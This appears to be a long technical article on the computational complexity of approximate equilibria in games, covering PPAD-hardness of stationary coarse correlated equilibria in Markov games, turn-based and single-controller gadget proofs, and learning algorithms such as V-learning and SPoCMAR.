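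This matters for PPAD because one can write the search for a loose end as a 3-SAT formula about as long as the circuits. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT therefore speeds up End of the Line too. But Deng and colleagues point out that the new algorithms reduce the exponent only by a power of a logarithm, which PPAD-ETH already allows for. An algorithm with an exponent of $n^{0.99}$ would refute PPAD-ETH. OpenAI's algorithm has no practical effect for now, because it is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, as Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

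The failure of ETH is still some reason to trust PPAD-ETH less, since people believed both largely because nobody had found a faster algorithm. If PPAD-ETH fails too, part of the result still holds. The translation between games does not rely on any assumption, so if polynomial-time algorithms existed for every fixed number of players at a single pair of values of $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$, they would give polynomial-time algorithms for every fixed tolerance above zero.

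Some limits on weak approximate equilibria need no assumption because they concern the amount of information required, not computing time. Rubinstein proved in 2016 that an algorithm that can only look up payoffs one at a time needs exponentially many queries in some two-action games. In 2022 Babichenko and Rubinstein proved a similar bound for players who each know only their own payoffs, as learning agents often do. For some fixed tolerance and share, the information they must exchange grows exponentially with the number of players, even if they have unlimited computing power.

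### Which tolerances are achievable

For a fixed tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a fixed number of players, an algorithm that Lipton, Markakis and Mehta described in 2003 finds an approximate equilibrium in more than polynomial but much less than exponential time. In any equilibrium of a two-player game with $n$ actions each, each player can replace its strategy with an even choice from a random sample of actions drawn from that strategy. If the samples have a size proportional to $\ln n/\varepsilon^2$, there is a positive chance that all the relevant payoffs hardly change. Some pair of samples therefore gives an approximate equilibrium, and the algorithm can find one by trying every pair of that size.

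This takes quasipolynomial time, $n^{O(\log n)}$. For $n = 1{,}000$, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$, while $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$. Quasipolynomial time is still impractical here, since with 100 actions and a tolerance of 0.1, $\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ is about 460, and there are more than $10^{100}$ samples of that size for each player. Rubinstein showed in 2016 that, under PPAD-ETH, no algorithm can do much better for every two-player game once the tolerance is small enough.

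Larger tolerances are easier to achieve. With two players, an algorithm can reach 1/2 by picking any action for player 1, finding player 2's best reply, and then finding player 1's best reply to that. Player 1 plays its two actions with equal probability, and player 2 plays its reply. Each player is making a best reply half the time, so neither can gain more than 1/2 by switching actions. Later polynomial-time algorithms lowered the tolerance to 0.3393 in 2008, 1/3 in 2023 and about 0.3095 in 2026 (Li and Li). Nobody knows whether the problem is easy or hard for tolerances between that figure and the small one in Rubinstein's result.

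The guarantees get worse as players are added. The best guarantee for three players is about 1/2. A known method turns a guarantee of $\alpha$ for $k$ players into one of $1/(2-\alpha)$ for $k+1$ players. Applying it repeatedly gives 2/3 for four players and 0.9 for eleven.

For graphical games with two actions per agent, 1/2 is the smallest fixed tolerance that a general fast method can guarantee. Agents can achieve it by ignoring their payoffs and tossing fair coins, because each then gets the average of its two actions' payoffs, which is at most 1/2 below the better one. Achieving any fixed tolerance below 1/2 is PPAD-hard.

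In a well-supported approximate equilibrium, every action that an agent ever uses must be within $\varepsilon$ of its best, whereas an ordinary approximate equilibrium lets an agent occasionally choose a terrible action. Finding a well-supported equilibrium in two-action graphical games is PPAD-hard for every fixed $\varepsilon$ below 1. Polymatrix games are easier because their payoffs are sums over pairs of agents. *Pure-Circuit* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for two-action polymatrix games at $\varepsilon = 1/3$ and proves PPAD-hardness for every smaller $\varepsilon$.

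With more than two actions, coin-tossing no longer guarantees a 1/2-approximate equilibrium. Deligkas, Fearnley and their co-authors conjectured that some polynomial-time algorithm could still find one in every graphical game. If PPAD-ETH holds, the theorem of Deng and colleagues rules this out even when each agent has a bounded number of neighbours, because a game with $C$ players is a graphical game in which each player has the other $C-1$ as neighbours.

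## Two agents in a discounted game: equilibria without memory

A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is easy to find in a single-round game with two agents. Linear programming finds an exact one, and simple learning rules approach one. But Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding even an approximate CCE is PPAD-hard when the game has many states and the plan must be stationary, meaning that the odds of each signal depend only on the current state. The problem is hard even when two agents take turns and the discount factor is 1/2, so that the steps after the tenth carry less than 0.1% of the total weight.

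The result is surprising because neither having many states nor adding a second agent makes the problem hard on its own. A single agent can efficiently learn a nearly optimal stationary strategy in an environment with many states, and two agents can efficiently find a CCE in a one-round game. The difficulty largely disappears if the plan may depend on the step number, as the next section explains.

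### Why linear programming stops working

In a one-round game, the unknowns are the probabilities of the joint actions, of which there are 25 if two agents have five actions each. An agent's payoff under the plan is a weighted sum of these probabilities, and so is its payoff from always playing some fixed action instead. The plan is a CCE if it satisfies ten linear inequalities, one for each agent and fixed action, and linear programming solves such systems quickly.

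In the resource game, the average of two CCEs need not be a CCE, as it would be if the CCE conditions were linear. With a discount factor of 0.9, permanent restraint and permanent grabbing are both equilibria and therefore CCEs. In their average, the agents follow a public signal at each step in G, so that both restrain with probability 1/2 and both grab otherwise. Each agent gets $1/(1-0.45)$, about 1.82, from this plan. An agent that rejects the plan and grabs at once gets 3 or 1 with equal probability, which is 2 on average, so the plan is not a CCE.

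More generally, if the signal is "both restrain" with probability $x$, following it is worth $1/(1-0.9x)$ and grabbing at once is worth $1+2x$. The plan is a CCE only if $x$ is 0 or at least 11/18, about 0.61. A linear program cannot describe this set of solutions because of the gap between 0 and 11/18. The gap appears because $x$ affects both the payoff at this step and the chance that there will be another step. When many states lead into one another, the payoffs become ratios of polynomials whose degree can grow with the number of states.

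This does not prove that the problem is hard, since another method might work despite the holes. The hardness proof uses games in which the agents take turns.

### Taking turns makes the signal useless

In a turn-based game, only one agent moves in each state, and its action alone determines both agents' payoffs and the next state. Since the agents never act at the same time, a signal drawn afresh at every step can only affect play by telling the agent whose turn it is what to do.

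That agent could toss a private coin with the same odds instead. This would change neither agent's payoff nor what either could gain by deviating. The agents' individual strategies in any stationary CCE therefore form a Nash equilibrium with the same tolerance, a property called equilibrium collapse. A fast method for finding stationary CCEs would also find stationary Nash equilibria in turn-based games, so proving that these Nash equilibria are hard to find is enough to show that stationary CCEs are too.

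Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford proved this for games in which the number of agents grows with the number of states. Daskalakis and colleagues reduced the number of agents to two. Both proofs build a game that simulates a circuit, with a few states for each gate. If a different agent moves in every state, each agent's payoffs can be set for its own gate. With only two agents, a payoff that gives an agent the right incentive at one gate may give it the wrong incentive at another. Daskalakis and colleagues avoid these conflicts by rebuilding the circuit, before they construct the game, according to an intricate colouring of its gates.

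### A gate made of payoffs

In 2025 Hansen and Nie found a much simpler proof, which starts from a version of Pure-Circuit with NOT and OR gates instead of NAND. Each node becomes a state where the agent whose turn it is plays 0 or 1. The node counts as 0 if that agent plays 1 less than about 5% of the time, as 1 if more than about 93%, and otherwise as undecided.

The circuit can be chosen so that its nodes fall into two groups, with every gate taking its inputs from one group and sending its outputs to the other. Agent 1 moves at the nodes in one group and agent 2 at those in the other, so they strictly alternate. An agent receives no reward in states where it moves, so it chooses an action based only on where that action leads.

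Consider a NOT gate with input $u$, where agent 2 moves, and output $v$, where agent 1 moves. Let $p$ be the probability that agent 2 plays 1 at $u$. Agent 1 receives 1 whenever agent 2 plays 1 at $u$. The discount factor is 1/2, and the values in the table are totals counted from the step where agent 1 moves.

| Agent 1's action at $v$ | What happens next | Value to agent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Agent 2 moves at $u$ | Between $p/2$ and $p/2 + 1/6$ |
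| **1** | Agent 1 receives 0.65 and the game is effectively over | 0.325 |

The extra 1/6 is the most that agent 1 could receive after $u$, whatever the rest of the circuit looks like, because it can receive a payoff only at every other step and $1/8 + 1/32 + \dots = 1/6$. If agent 2 never plays 1 at $u$, going there is worth at most 1/6, so agent 1 prefers the fixed payoff and plays 1. If agent 2 always plays 1 at $u$, going there is worth at least 1/2, so agent 1 plays 0. In both cases the output is the opposite of the input.

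At the other gates, the agent also chooses between visiting an input state and receiving a fixed reward. For an OR gate, action 1 leads to one of the two input states with equal probability, and action 0 leads to a reward of 0.43, worth 0.215. Action 1 is worth at most 0.167 if neither input agent ever plays 1, and at least 0.25 if at least one of them always does.

PURIFY has two output states. In each, action 1 visits $u$ and action 0 takes a fixed payment, worth 0.44 at the first output and 0.22 at the second. If $p$ is at most 0.49, visiting $u$ is worth at most 0.412, so the first output is 0. If $p$ is at least 0.49, visiting $u$ is worth at least 0.245, so the second output is 1. At least one output is therefore always definite, even if the input is undecided.

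The construction also works for approximate equilibria. Suppose $p$ is below 0.05 and agent 1 plays 0 at $v$ with probability 0.07 when it should play 1. It could then gain about 0.009 by switching. Hansen and Nie show that the problem is PPAD-hard for every tolerance below

$$\frac{3-2\sqrt2}{288}\approx 0.0006.$$

Here payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the tolerance is on the averaged scale, so it corresponds to 0.0012 in total. The earlier proofs established hardness only for some unspecified constant. Hansen and Nie still consider their bound quite small, and it remains open whether a fast method could find equilibria with a tolerance of, say, 0.01.

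### Equilibrium from every state or only from the start

The gates work only if agent 1 has the right incentive at $v$, even if play rarely reaches $v$. The proof therefore concerns plans where no agent could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, whatever the starting state. A weaker requirement limits only each agent's average gain to $\varepsilon$ when the starting state is drawn from a given distribution.

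A plan can be a good approximate equilibrium from the starting distribution but a poor one from a particular state. If the game starts in one of 1,000 states with equal probability, and an agent could gain 0.5 by deviating from the plan in one of them and nothing in the other 999, its average gain is only 0.0005.

Daskalakis and colleagues point out that the weaker requirement is the natural one for learning. Agents that always start from the same distribution may never reach some states, so no learning method can guarantee that they will behave well in those states.

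For the weaker requirement, Daskalakis and colleagues proved PPAD-hardness at a tolerance of $c/S$, where $S$ is the number of states and $c$ is a constant. With a tolerance this small, a single broken gate raises the average gain above the tolerance. If the tolerance stays fixed as the game grows, a small share of the gates can break without raising the average gain above it. Whether the problem is still hard then depends on whether it is hard to satisfy most of a circuit's gates. The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture asserts that it is, and Daskalakis and colleagues could prove hardness at a fixed tolerance only by assuming the conjecture.

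OpenAI proved the conjecture in September 2026, which removes that assumption. Daskalakis and colleagues had used a version of the conjecture for an older type of circuit with continuous values, but Deligkas and colleagues showed that it is equivalent to the version for Pure-Circuit. Finding a stationary CCE is therefore PPAD-hard at some fixed tolerance under either requirement, even for two agents who take turns.

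Deng and colleagues showed in 2021 that finding an approximate stationary Nash equilibrium is in PPAD. Every such equilibrium is also an approximate CCE, so finding an approximate stationary CCE is in PPAD too. Together with the hardness result, this makes both problems PPAD-complete.

### Exact equilibria

In the resource game, two agents move simultaneously and all payoffs are whole numbers, yet the game has an equilibrium with an irrational grabbing probability. Hansen and Nie prove that if two agents take turns instead, and all the numbers in the game's description are rational, then an exact stationary equilibrium with rational probabilities always exists, and finding one is in PPAD.

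The proof first searches for the equilibrium payoffs, then works out the probabilities. Searching for both at once would require multiplying unknown probabilities by unknown payoffs. The circuits that characterise PPAD can add, take maxima and multiply by constants, but they cannot multiply two unknowns.

With two agents, the search can avoid these products. Suppose that in some state agent 1 has two actions that are equally good for itself but worth 2 and 6 to agent 2. By choosing between them at random, agent 1 can give agent 2 any expected payoff from 2 to 6. For example, playing the second action with probability 3/4 gives agent 2 an expected payoff of 5. The search therefore only has to keep agent 2's payoff within that range. Once it has found payoffs that are consistent across all states, linear programming finds probabilities that produce them.

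With a third agent, the same probabilities have to produce the right payoffs for both of the other two agents, so the two payoffs can no longer be chosen separately in the search. For example, if the two actions are worth 1 and 9 to agent 3, then giving agent 2 a payoff of 5 means giving agent 3 exactly 7.

Hansen and Nie also describe three-agent games in which the only stationary equilibrium is irrational. The agents take turns in a circle, and each can stop the game or pass the turn on. As in the three-player quitting game, whoever stops gets 1, which is good for the previous agent and bad for the next one. In one of these games, the previous agent receives 466/7 and the next one −680/7. With a discount factor of 1/2, an agent is willing to randomise only if passing is also worth 1. If each agent passes with probability $x$, this requires

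$$1=(1-x)\frac{233}{7}-x(1-x)\frac{170}{7}+\frac{x^2}{8}.$$

The terms on the right cover the cases where the next agent stops, where the one after that stops, and where the turn returns to the original agent. The only solution between 0 and 1 is $x=(1612-252\sqrt2)/1367$, about 0.919, which is irrational. Hansen and Nie show that the game has no other stationary equilibrium, so an algorithm restricted to rational numbers cannot write down a stationary equilibrium exactly.

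With four agents, finding an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, a problem that also came up for stationary strategies in undiscounted games. The proof uses the same construction as before. Versions of the three-agent game produce the square roots, and the fourth agent chooses between a random one of these games and a fixed payment. A known method quickly detects when the sum equals the whole number, so the reduction only has to handle cases where they differ.

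The fourth agent's choice may depend on a difference many decimal places out, too small for any practical agent to notice. The number of agents matters much less for approximate equilibria, since finding one is PPAD-complete with two agents and remains in PPAD with more.

### One agent controls where the game goes

The hardness proofs above use games in which each agent controls the transitions from its own states. In a single-controller game, only one agent's actions affect the next state, although every agent's actions can affect the payoffs. For example, a network defender might keep reconfiguring a system while an attacker's choices affect only what each side gains from the current configuration.

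There were reasons to hope that a stationary CCE would be easy to find when only one agent, the controller, can influence the future. The other agents only have to do well at each step, and the controller faces an ordinary Markov decision process once their behaviour is fixed. The known hardness proofs also relied on equilibrium collapse, which is not guaranteed in these games, so finding a CCE might have been hard only where it amounted to finding a Nash equilibrium.

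Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, prove that the problem is still PPAD-complete with two agents who have two actions each. They also start from Pure-Circuit, but now both agents act in the state that represents a node. One is the controller, and the other can be called the follower. Their payoffs are the same at every node:

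| | Follower plays 0 | Follower plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller plays 0** | Controller 0, follower 1 | Controller 1, follower 0 |
| **Controller plays 1** | Controller 0, follower 0 | Controller 1, follower 1 |

The follower wants to match the controller. The controller wants the follower to play 1, but its own action doesn't affect its payoff at this step, so it chooses according to where each action leads. The node's value is 0 if the follower plays 1 with probability at most 1/4, 1 if that probability is at least 3/4, and undecided in between.

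The discount factor is 1/16, so 15/16 of the weight falls on the current step. The values below are averages per step, so a state that gives a reward of 1/2 at every step forever has value 1/2.

In the output state of a NOT gate, the controller's action 0 leads to the input state, and action 1 leads to a state that gives it a reward of 1/2 forever. If the follower plays 1 in the input state with probability at most 1/4, the input state is worth at most 19/64 (about 0.30) to the controller, so action 1 is better. If that probability is at least 3/4, the input state is worth at least 45/64 (about 0.70), so action 0 is better. OR and PURIFY gates work the same way with different fixed rewards.

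The proof has to show that the agents act on these differences even if a signal correlates their actions. It does this with two conditions, which Farina and colleagues call the controller-forcing gadget and the copy gadget.

Under controller-forcing, if one action leads to a future worth at least 1/256 more than the other, the controller must play it with probability at least 15/16. Otherwise, it plays the worse action with probability more than 1/16. Since the discount factor is 1/16, switching to the better action would then gain it more than $1/16 \times 1/16 \times 1/256 = 1/65{,}536$. The switch does not reduce its payoff at the current step, because the follower's behaviour stays the same.

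Copying then passes the controller's choice on to the follower. Suppose the controller plays 1 with probability 15/16 but the follower does so with probability at most 3/4. Even with the best possible signal, they both play 1 at most 3/4 of the time and both play 0 at most 1/16 of the time, so they match with probability at most 13/16. A follower that ignores the signal and always plays 1 matches with probability 15/16, a gain of at least 1/8 at this step. The whole future has a weight of only 1/16, so even after the largest possible later loss, the follower's net gain is at least 7/128, about 0.055.

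A signal cannot prevent this because it has little to coordinate when one agent nearly always does the same thing. A definite input therefore gives the controller a clear preference. The controller acts on it, the follower copies the controller, and the output is definite too. The proof works for any tolerance below 1/65,536 if the plan must be an equilibrium from every state. It also extends to every fixed discount factor from 1/16 up to 1, because adding a chance of staying in the same state can compensate for a higher discount factor.

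### Hardness without collapse

When one agent has no clear preference, the plan can still be strongly correlated. Farina and colleagues give an example with three gates. In one state, the agents follow a shared signal, playing 1 together with probability 1/5 and 0 together otherwise, so the follower always matches. This is part of an exact CCE. If the agents instead randomised independently with the same odds, they would match with probability $1/25 + 16/25 = 0.68$. The follower could raise this to 0.8 by always playing 0, so the independent strategies do not form a Nash equilibrium.

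Equilibrium collapse links the difficulty of finding a CCE to that of finding a Nash equilibrium, but it does not determine whether the two problems are easy or hard. In turn-based games, it makes a CCE as hard to find as a Nash equilibrium. In single-controller games where collapse holds, it makes a Nash equilibrium easy to find, and a learning method that Anagnostides and colleagues described in 2024 finds stationary ones efficiently.

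Correlation is a bigger problem if the plan only has to be an equilibrium from the starting distribution. Ignoring the signal may help the follower in states where it copies badly but hurt it in states where the signal helps it match, and these effects can cancel out on average. Farina and colleagues therefore give the controller a tiny bonus for not matching the follower. If the signal masks bad copying in this way, the controller can gain by choosing its actions independently, with the same probabilities as before. Either the follower or the controller then has a reason to deviate.

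For this weaker requirement, the proof without the conjecture covers only tolerances below about $10^{-7}/S^2$, which is $10^{-13}$ for 1,000 states and $10^{-19}$ for a million. With the conjecture proved, the problem is hard at some tolerance that does not shrink as the game grows, though that tolerance may still be tiny. If the hard circuits were those in which satisfying 99% of the gates is difficult, the formula in the proof would give a tolerance of about $5 \times 10^{-12}$.

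The result also explains why Farina and colleagues had failed to find a simpler proof that a stationary CCE exists in these games. In one-round games, the duality argument that underlies linear programming can prove that CCEs exist, without a fixed-point theorem like Kakutani's. Farina and colleagues tried to combine such an argument with Shapley's contraction, but the conditions for different states depended on one another, which produced false solutions. If a well-behaved contraction existed, every problem in PPAD would also belong to PLS, a class of problems that can be solved by making one small improvement after another. Complexity theorists consider this unlikely.

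### An easy case

The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the controller's actions affect only the next state and not anyone's payoff. The other agents then in effect play a separate one-round game in each state, because their actions don't affect which state comes next. They can find a CCE for each game by linear programming. With their behaviour fixed, the controller solves a Markov decision process.

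The hard games differ from this case only in that the follower's payoff depends on whether it matches the controller. Without that dependence, the follower would have no reason to copy the controller, and the circuit could not pass values from one gate to the next.

### A plan drawn once from a shared seed

A different relaxation keeps the controller's influence on payoffs but changes when the signal is drawn. The agents can draw one shared random seed at the start, rather than receiving a fresh signal at every step as before, and use it to choose a stationary strategy for each agent to follow for the whole game.

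The plan that failed earlier in the resource game works if the agents toss the coin only once, then either both restrain forever or both grab. Each agent can expect $(10+1)/2=5.5$. An agent that rejects the plan before the toss gets on average 2 by grabbing at once or 5 by always restraining. Both are less than 5.5, so the single toss gives a CCE, although tossing the same coin at every step does not.

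For single-controller games, Farina and colleagues point out that agents can learn such a plan efficiently. Each agent uses a no-regret rule, so that after many repetitions its average payoff is at most slightly below that of the best fixed stationary strategy in hindsight. The agents record the strategies they used in each of 1,000 repetitions and later pick one entry at random. If their average regret is small after the 1,000 repetitions, the result is an approximate CCE. Besides their strategies, the agents only need to remember which entry they picked, which takes ten bits.

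No-regret learning over whole strategies can be slow because there are so many of them. With 50 states and two actions in each, an agent has about $10^{15}$ deterministic stationary strategies. The problem is manageable when the game has a single controller, an agent whose strategy alone determines how often the game visits each state. The controller's payoff is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Once the controller's strategy is fixed, every other agent's payoff is also linear in the probabilities that make up that agent's own strategy. Efficient no-regret rules exist for such linear problems, and they don't require listing the strategies one by one.

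This does not contradict the hardness theorem, because a plan drawn from a seed is not a stationary CCE in the earlier sense. The seed links the agents' actions across states and across visits to the same state, which is impossible with a fresh signal at each step.

The guarantee is also weaker in that it compares the plan only with stationary alternatives. An agent with memory can sometimes infer from the others' first moves which strategies the seed picked for them, and then gain by abandoning its own. This can't happen with a fresh signal at every step, because earlier moves then give no information about later signals.

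## Plans that change over time and rely on a shared signal

A stationary CCE is hard to find because the plan must use the same probabilities every time the game returns to a state. If the probabilities can also depend on the step number, a designer who knows the game can use backward induction on a shortened version of it to compute an approximate CCE in time polynomial in the size of the payoff tables.

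### Solving the game from the end

With a discount factor of 0.9 and payoffs between 0 and 1 at every step, everything after step $L$ is worth at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{L}}{1-\gamma}=10\times 0.9^{L}.$$

For $L=66$ this is 0.0096. No agent can gain as much as 0.01 after step 66, whatever the agents do, so the plan can have them act at random from then on.

At step 66, each state is a one-round game. Linear programming finds a CCE for it, and the payoffs of that CCE are the state's value at that step. The designer then works back to step 1, adding the discounted value of the next state to the immediate payoffs at each step, as in Shapley's algorithm. With 50 states, this takes 3,300 linear programs. Linear programming works here because the later steps have already fixed the value of each next state.

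An agent that rejects the plan cannot gain at step 66, so it cannot gain from step 65 onwards either. The same argument applies at every earlier step, which leaves only the tail to account for.

However, backward induction can pick a poor CCE. In the resource game, agents have no reason to show restraint at the fixed last step, and therefore none at any earlier step, so the method has both agents grab at step 1 and get 1 each. If they instead showed restraint for 66 steps and grabbed at step 67, each would get about 9.99, and neither could gain more than 0.0012 by deviating. That plan is an approximate equilibrium of the full game, but the method does not find it because it searches only for exact CCEs of the shortened game.

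### Learning a plan in an unknown game

Agents that don't know the payoffs or transitions have to learn them by playing the game over many episodes, each a run from the first step to the cut-off. Ten agents with ten actions each have $10^{10}$ joint actions in every state, too many to try. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) calls this the curse of multiagents and gives an algorithm that avoids it.

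In V-learning, each agent keeps, for every state and step, an estimate of its total payoff from there on, a count of its visits, and the probabilities with which it picks its actions. On each visit it draws an action from these probabilities and observes its payoff and the next state. It then moves its estimate towards the payoff plus its estimate for the next state, plus a bonus that encourages exploration. With $H$ steps per episode, the $t$-th visit gets a weight of $(H+1)/(H+t)$. For $H=66$, the hundredth visit still has a weight of 0.40, so the estimate depends mostly on recent visits. A no-regret rule for that state and step then adjusts the probabilities, using only the payoff of the action the agent took. No agent needs to see the others' actions or store values for joint actions.

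Agents follow the learned plan by replaying this record. Before play starts, they all receive the same random seed, which selects one past episode. At each step, they look up the current state, use the seed to pick an earlier visit to it, and choose actions with the probabilities they used on that visit. The next lookup starts from the episode of that visit. These nested lookups are necessary because each estimate averages over earlier episodes, whose own estimates averaged over still earlier ones. Because the agents share a seed, they all replay the same episode at each step without having to communicate again.

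Jin and colleagues prove that the result is an $\varepsilon$-approximate CCE after about

$$\frac{H^5SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here $S$ is the number of states and $A$ is the largest number of actions that any one agent has. The number of agents matters only through a logarithm.

For ten agents with ten actions each, 50 states, 66 undiscounted steps and a tolerance of 1 (an agent's total payoff can be as high as 66), the formula gives about $6\times10^{11}$ episodes, or 20 years at a thousand episodes a second. The bound for an earlier method, which estimated the whole game, was about $5\times10^{20}$ episodes. No algorithm can guarantee success with fewer than about $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, or 40 hours at the same speed. Mao and Başar (2021) independently proved a slightly weaker bound, with $H^6$ in place of $H^5$, in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement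 Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games*. A fifth power of the episode length also appears in *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026), which adapts V-learning to games where each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and an aggregate of the others'.

### Removing the dependence on the past

A V-learning plan depends on more than the state and the step, because the episode the agents are replaying depends on the states they have passed through. After proving that stationary CCEs are hard to compute, Daskalakis and colleagues gave an algorithm, SPoCMAR, whose plan depends only on the state and the step.

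SPoCMAR works in stages, and within each stage it works backwards from the last step. To learn what to do at step 40, for example, the agents follow plans from earlier stages to reach various states at that step, then use their no-regret rules to choose actions there. Each rule is scored on the immediate payoff plus the estimated value of the plan already learned for step 41 onwards. The new plan for each state at step 40 is to pick at random from the joint actions the agents took there.

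The difficulty is exploration, because a state may come up only after one particular joint action out of $10^{10}$, and finding it could take about that many attempts. SPoCMAR doesn't have to find such a state unless the plan reaches it or a single agent could reach it by leaving the plan, since a CCE only has to withstand a deviation by one agent. The algorithm treats every poorly explored state as if it gave the maximum reward, so an agent that could reach one alone would eventually do so by following its no-regret rule.

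After each stage, the agents check whether the new plan reaches any unexplored state. If it does, they add the plan to their collection and start another stage; otherwise they stop. With 50 states and 66 steps, there are at most 3,301 stages, because every stage except the last adds at least one new combination of state and step.

The drawback is a bound of about $H^{10}S^3A/\varepsilon^3$ episodes, or $2\times10^{24}$ in the example above. The agents also need shared random bits throughout learning, whereas with V-learning they need them only when carrying out the finished plan.

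### Why independent learners cannot do without the seed

In a one-round game, agents need no shared seed during learning or afterwards. If each agent independently uses a no-regret rule, the record of their play is an approximate CCE. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) prove in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* that this fails in stochastic games if agents may deviate to strategies that react to the history. Unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm, no polynomial-time method can guarantee low regret for both agents in every two-agent game when each agent picks a Markov strategy for each episode. This holds even if one program knows the game and chooses both agents' strategies.

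The proof takes a one-round game and repeats it many times within each episode. Suppose the agents have a list of $T$ strategy pairs, one per episode, with low regret. They are assigned a random pair from the list, and one agent considers deviating. By watching the other's actions, it can gradually work out which pair was drawn, or at least predict the other's next move almost as well as if it knew. A standard forecasting rule does this with total excess logarithmic loss of at most $\ln T$, however long the episode lasts. For a million pairs, this bound is about 14. After a short learning period, the deviator can therefore play a near-best reply at almost every step.

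If none of the strategy pairs were close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game at any step, at least one agent would gain a lot by deviating in this way, which would contradict low regret. So some entry must contain an approximate Nash equilibrium, and a program can find it by checking each entry at each state and step. Low-regret learning would therefore solve a PPAD-hard problem.

Under the same assumption, the strategies V-learning uses during training therefore cannot have low regret in every game. The argument does not apply to its finished plan because that plan mixes so many strategy combinations, up to $K^{KHS+1}$ after $K$ episodes, that a deviating player could not tell within one episode which one the seed has selected.

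Agents whose strategies depend on history might try to keep a list low-regret by punishing anyone who deviates. Foster and colleagues block this by adding a third agent, the kibitzer, which picks one of the other two agents and suggests an action. The kibitzer's payoff is what that agent would gain by switching to the action, and the advised agent loses the same amount. The kibitzer can always secure at least 0, so the others cannot punish it by pushing its payoff below that. The problem is therefore hard for three agents, assuming that randomised algorithms cannot solve PPAD problems quickly either. Foster and colleagues leave the question open for two agents with history-dependent strategies, and a polynomial-time algorithm exists for finding Nash equilibria of repeated two-player games.

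If the game is unknown and has many agents, the obstacle no longer depends on any unproved assumption. Foster and colleagues show that the number of observations needed for low regret grows exponentially with the number of agents, even with unlimited computing power.

A shared seed removes all these obstacles. With a million episodes, for example, agents can run V-learning for the first 10,000 and follow the resulting plan for the other 990,000. Their average regret shrinks as the number of episodes grows.

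Another option is to consider only deviations that don't use memory. In some settings, an independent learning method has low regret against these deviations, but the resulting guarantee can be very weak. In a two-step game that Foster and colleagues describe, every strategy without memory earns an agent 1/2 on average against a certain opponent, but remembering the first step earns it 3/4.

Agents learning independently can reach outcomes that withstand history-dependent deviations if they have enough time. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) gives a rule under which agents adjust more slowly at early steps than at late ones. A change at an early step alters how often each later state comes up, so adjusting slowly there gives the agents a more stable problem to learn at later steps. After $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, the error is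 on the order of $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$. With 66 steps per episode, halving the error takes about $10^{20}$ times as many episodes.

In a discounted game, the number of steps that matter grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so the total time is quasipolynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. Yorulmaz and colleagues also show that polynomial time is impossible for independent learners if PPAD-ETH holds and the tolerance shrinks as the game grows. They state PPAD-ETH without the usual allowance for logarithmic factors, and the 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 refute that strict version. Their conclusion still follows from the usual version, because it relies on Rubinstein's bound for two-player games, which already allows for such factors.

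### What a CCE promises

Even when agents have learned a CCE, they may have reasons to depart from it. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise, each gets 0. A driver can also honk, which lowers that driver's payoff by 0.1 and has no other effect. Under the plan, a shared coin toss determines which side both drivers keep to, and both honk whatever the result.

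Each driver gets 0.9. A driver who rejects the plan before the toss has to guess the side and gets 0.5 on average, so the plan is a CCE. Yet honking is strictly dominated, meaning that keeping to the same side quietly is better whatever the other driver does. A driver who knows that the toss came up "left" would rather keep left without honking. The plan would still be a CCE if honking reduced a driver's payoff by 0.5, half of what the driver could get.

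The plan also fails without the toss. If each driver picks a side at random and honks, they pass safely only half the time and get 0.4 on average. Agents that have learned a CCE therefore need a signal that reaches all of them, or a common seed and matching records of past play.

Agents following some no-regret rules would abandon the horn anyway, because these rules shift weight away from an action that keeps earning less than another. But a designer who knows only that the agents are in a CCE cannot count on this.

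A correlated equilibrium is stricter because it requires that no agent can gain by disobeying its private recommendation, even after seeing it. This rules out dominated actions, so the drivers' plan is a correlated equilibrium only if the horn is removed.

The matching requirement for learners is low swap regret. Ordinary regret compares an agent's payoff with what it would have earned by always playing one fixed action, while swap regret compares it with what the agent would have earned by replacing each action, every time it was played, with the best substitute for that action. A driver's best substitute for "left with horn" is "left", and the best substitute for "right with horn" is "right". Under the plan, the driver has low ordinary regret but a swap regret of 0.1 per round.

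Jin and colleagues show that V-learning finds an approximate correlated equilibrium if the no-regret rule at each state keeps swap regret low. The bound rises to $H^5SA^2/\varepsilon^2$, which is ten times the bound for a coarse correlated equilibrium when each agent has ten actions.

### When agents can read the whole plan in advance

In V-learning's correlated equilibria, each agent sees a recommendation only when it has to act. An AI agent might instead receive its complete strategy before deployment and inspect it. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) studies the stricter condition needed in this case. In a normal-form correlated equilibrium, no agent gains by deviating even after reading its recommendations for every situation.

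They show with a small game that backward induction can fail this test. Agent 1 can stop and collect 1.25, or go on to meet agent 2 at a concert. If both choose Bach, agent 1 gets 2 and agent 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, agent 1 gets 1 and agent 2 gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0. A fair coin toss between the two concerts is a correlated equilibrium of the second step and gives agent 1 an average of 1.5, so under the plan agent 1 goes on. But if agent 1 reads in advance that its recommendation will be Stravinsky, it stops, because going on would give it only 1 instead of 1.25.

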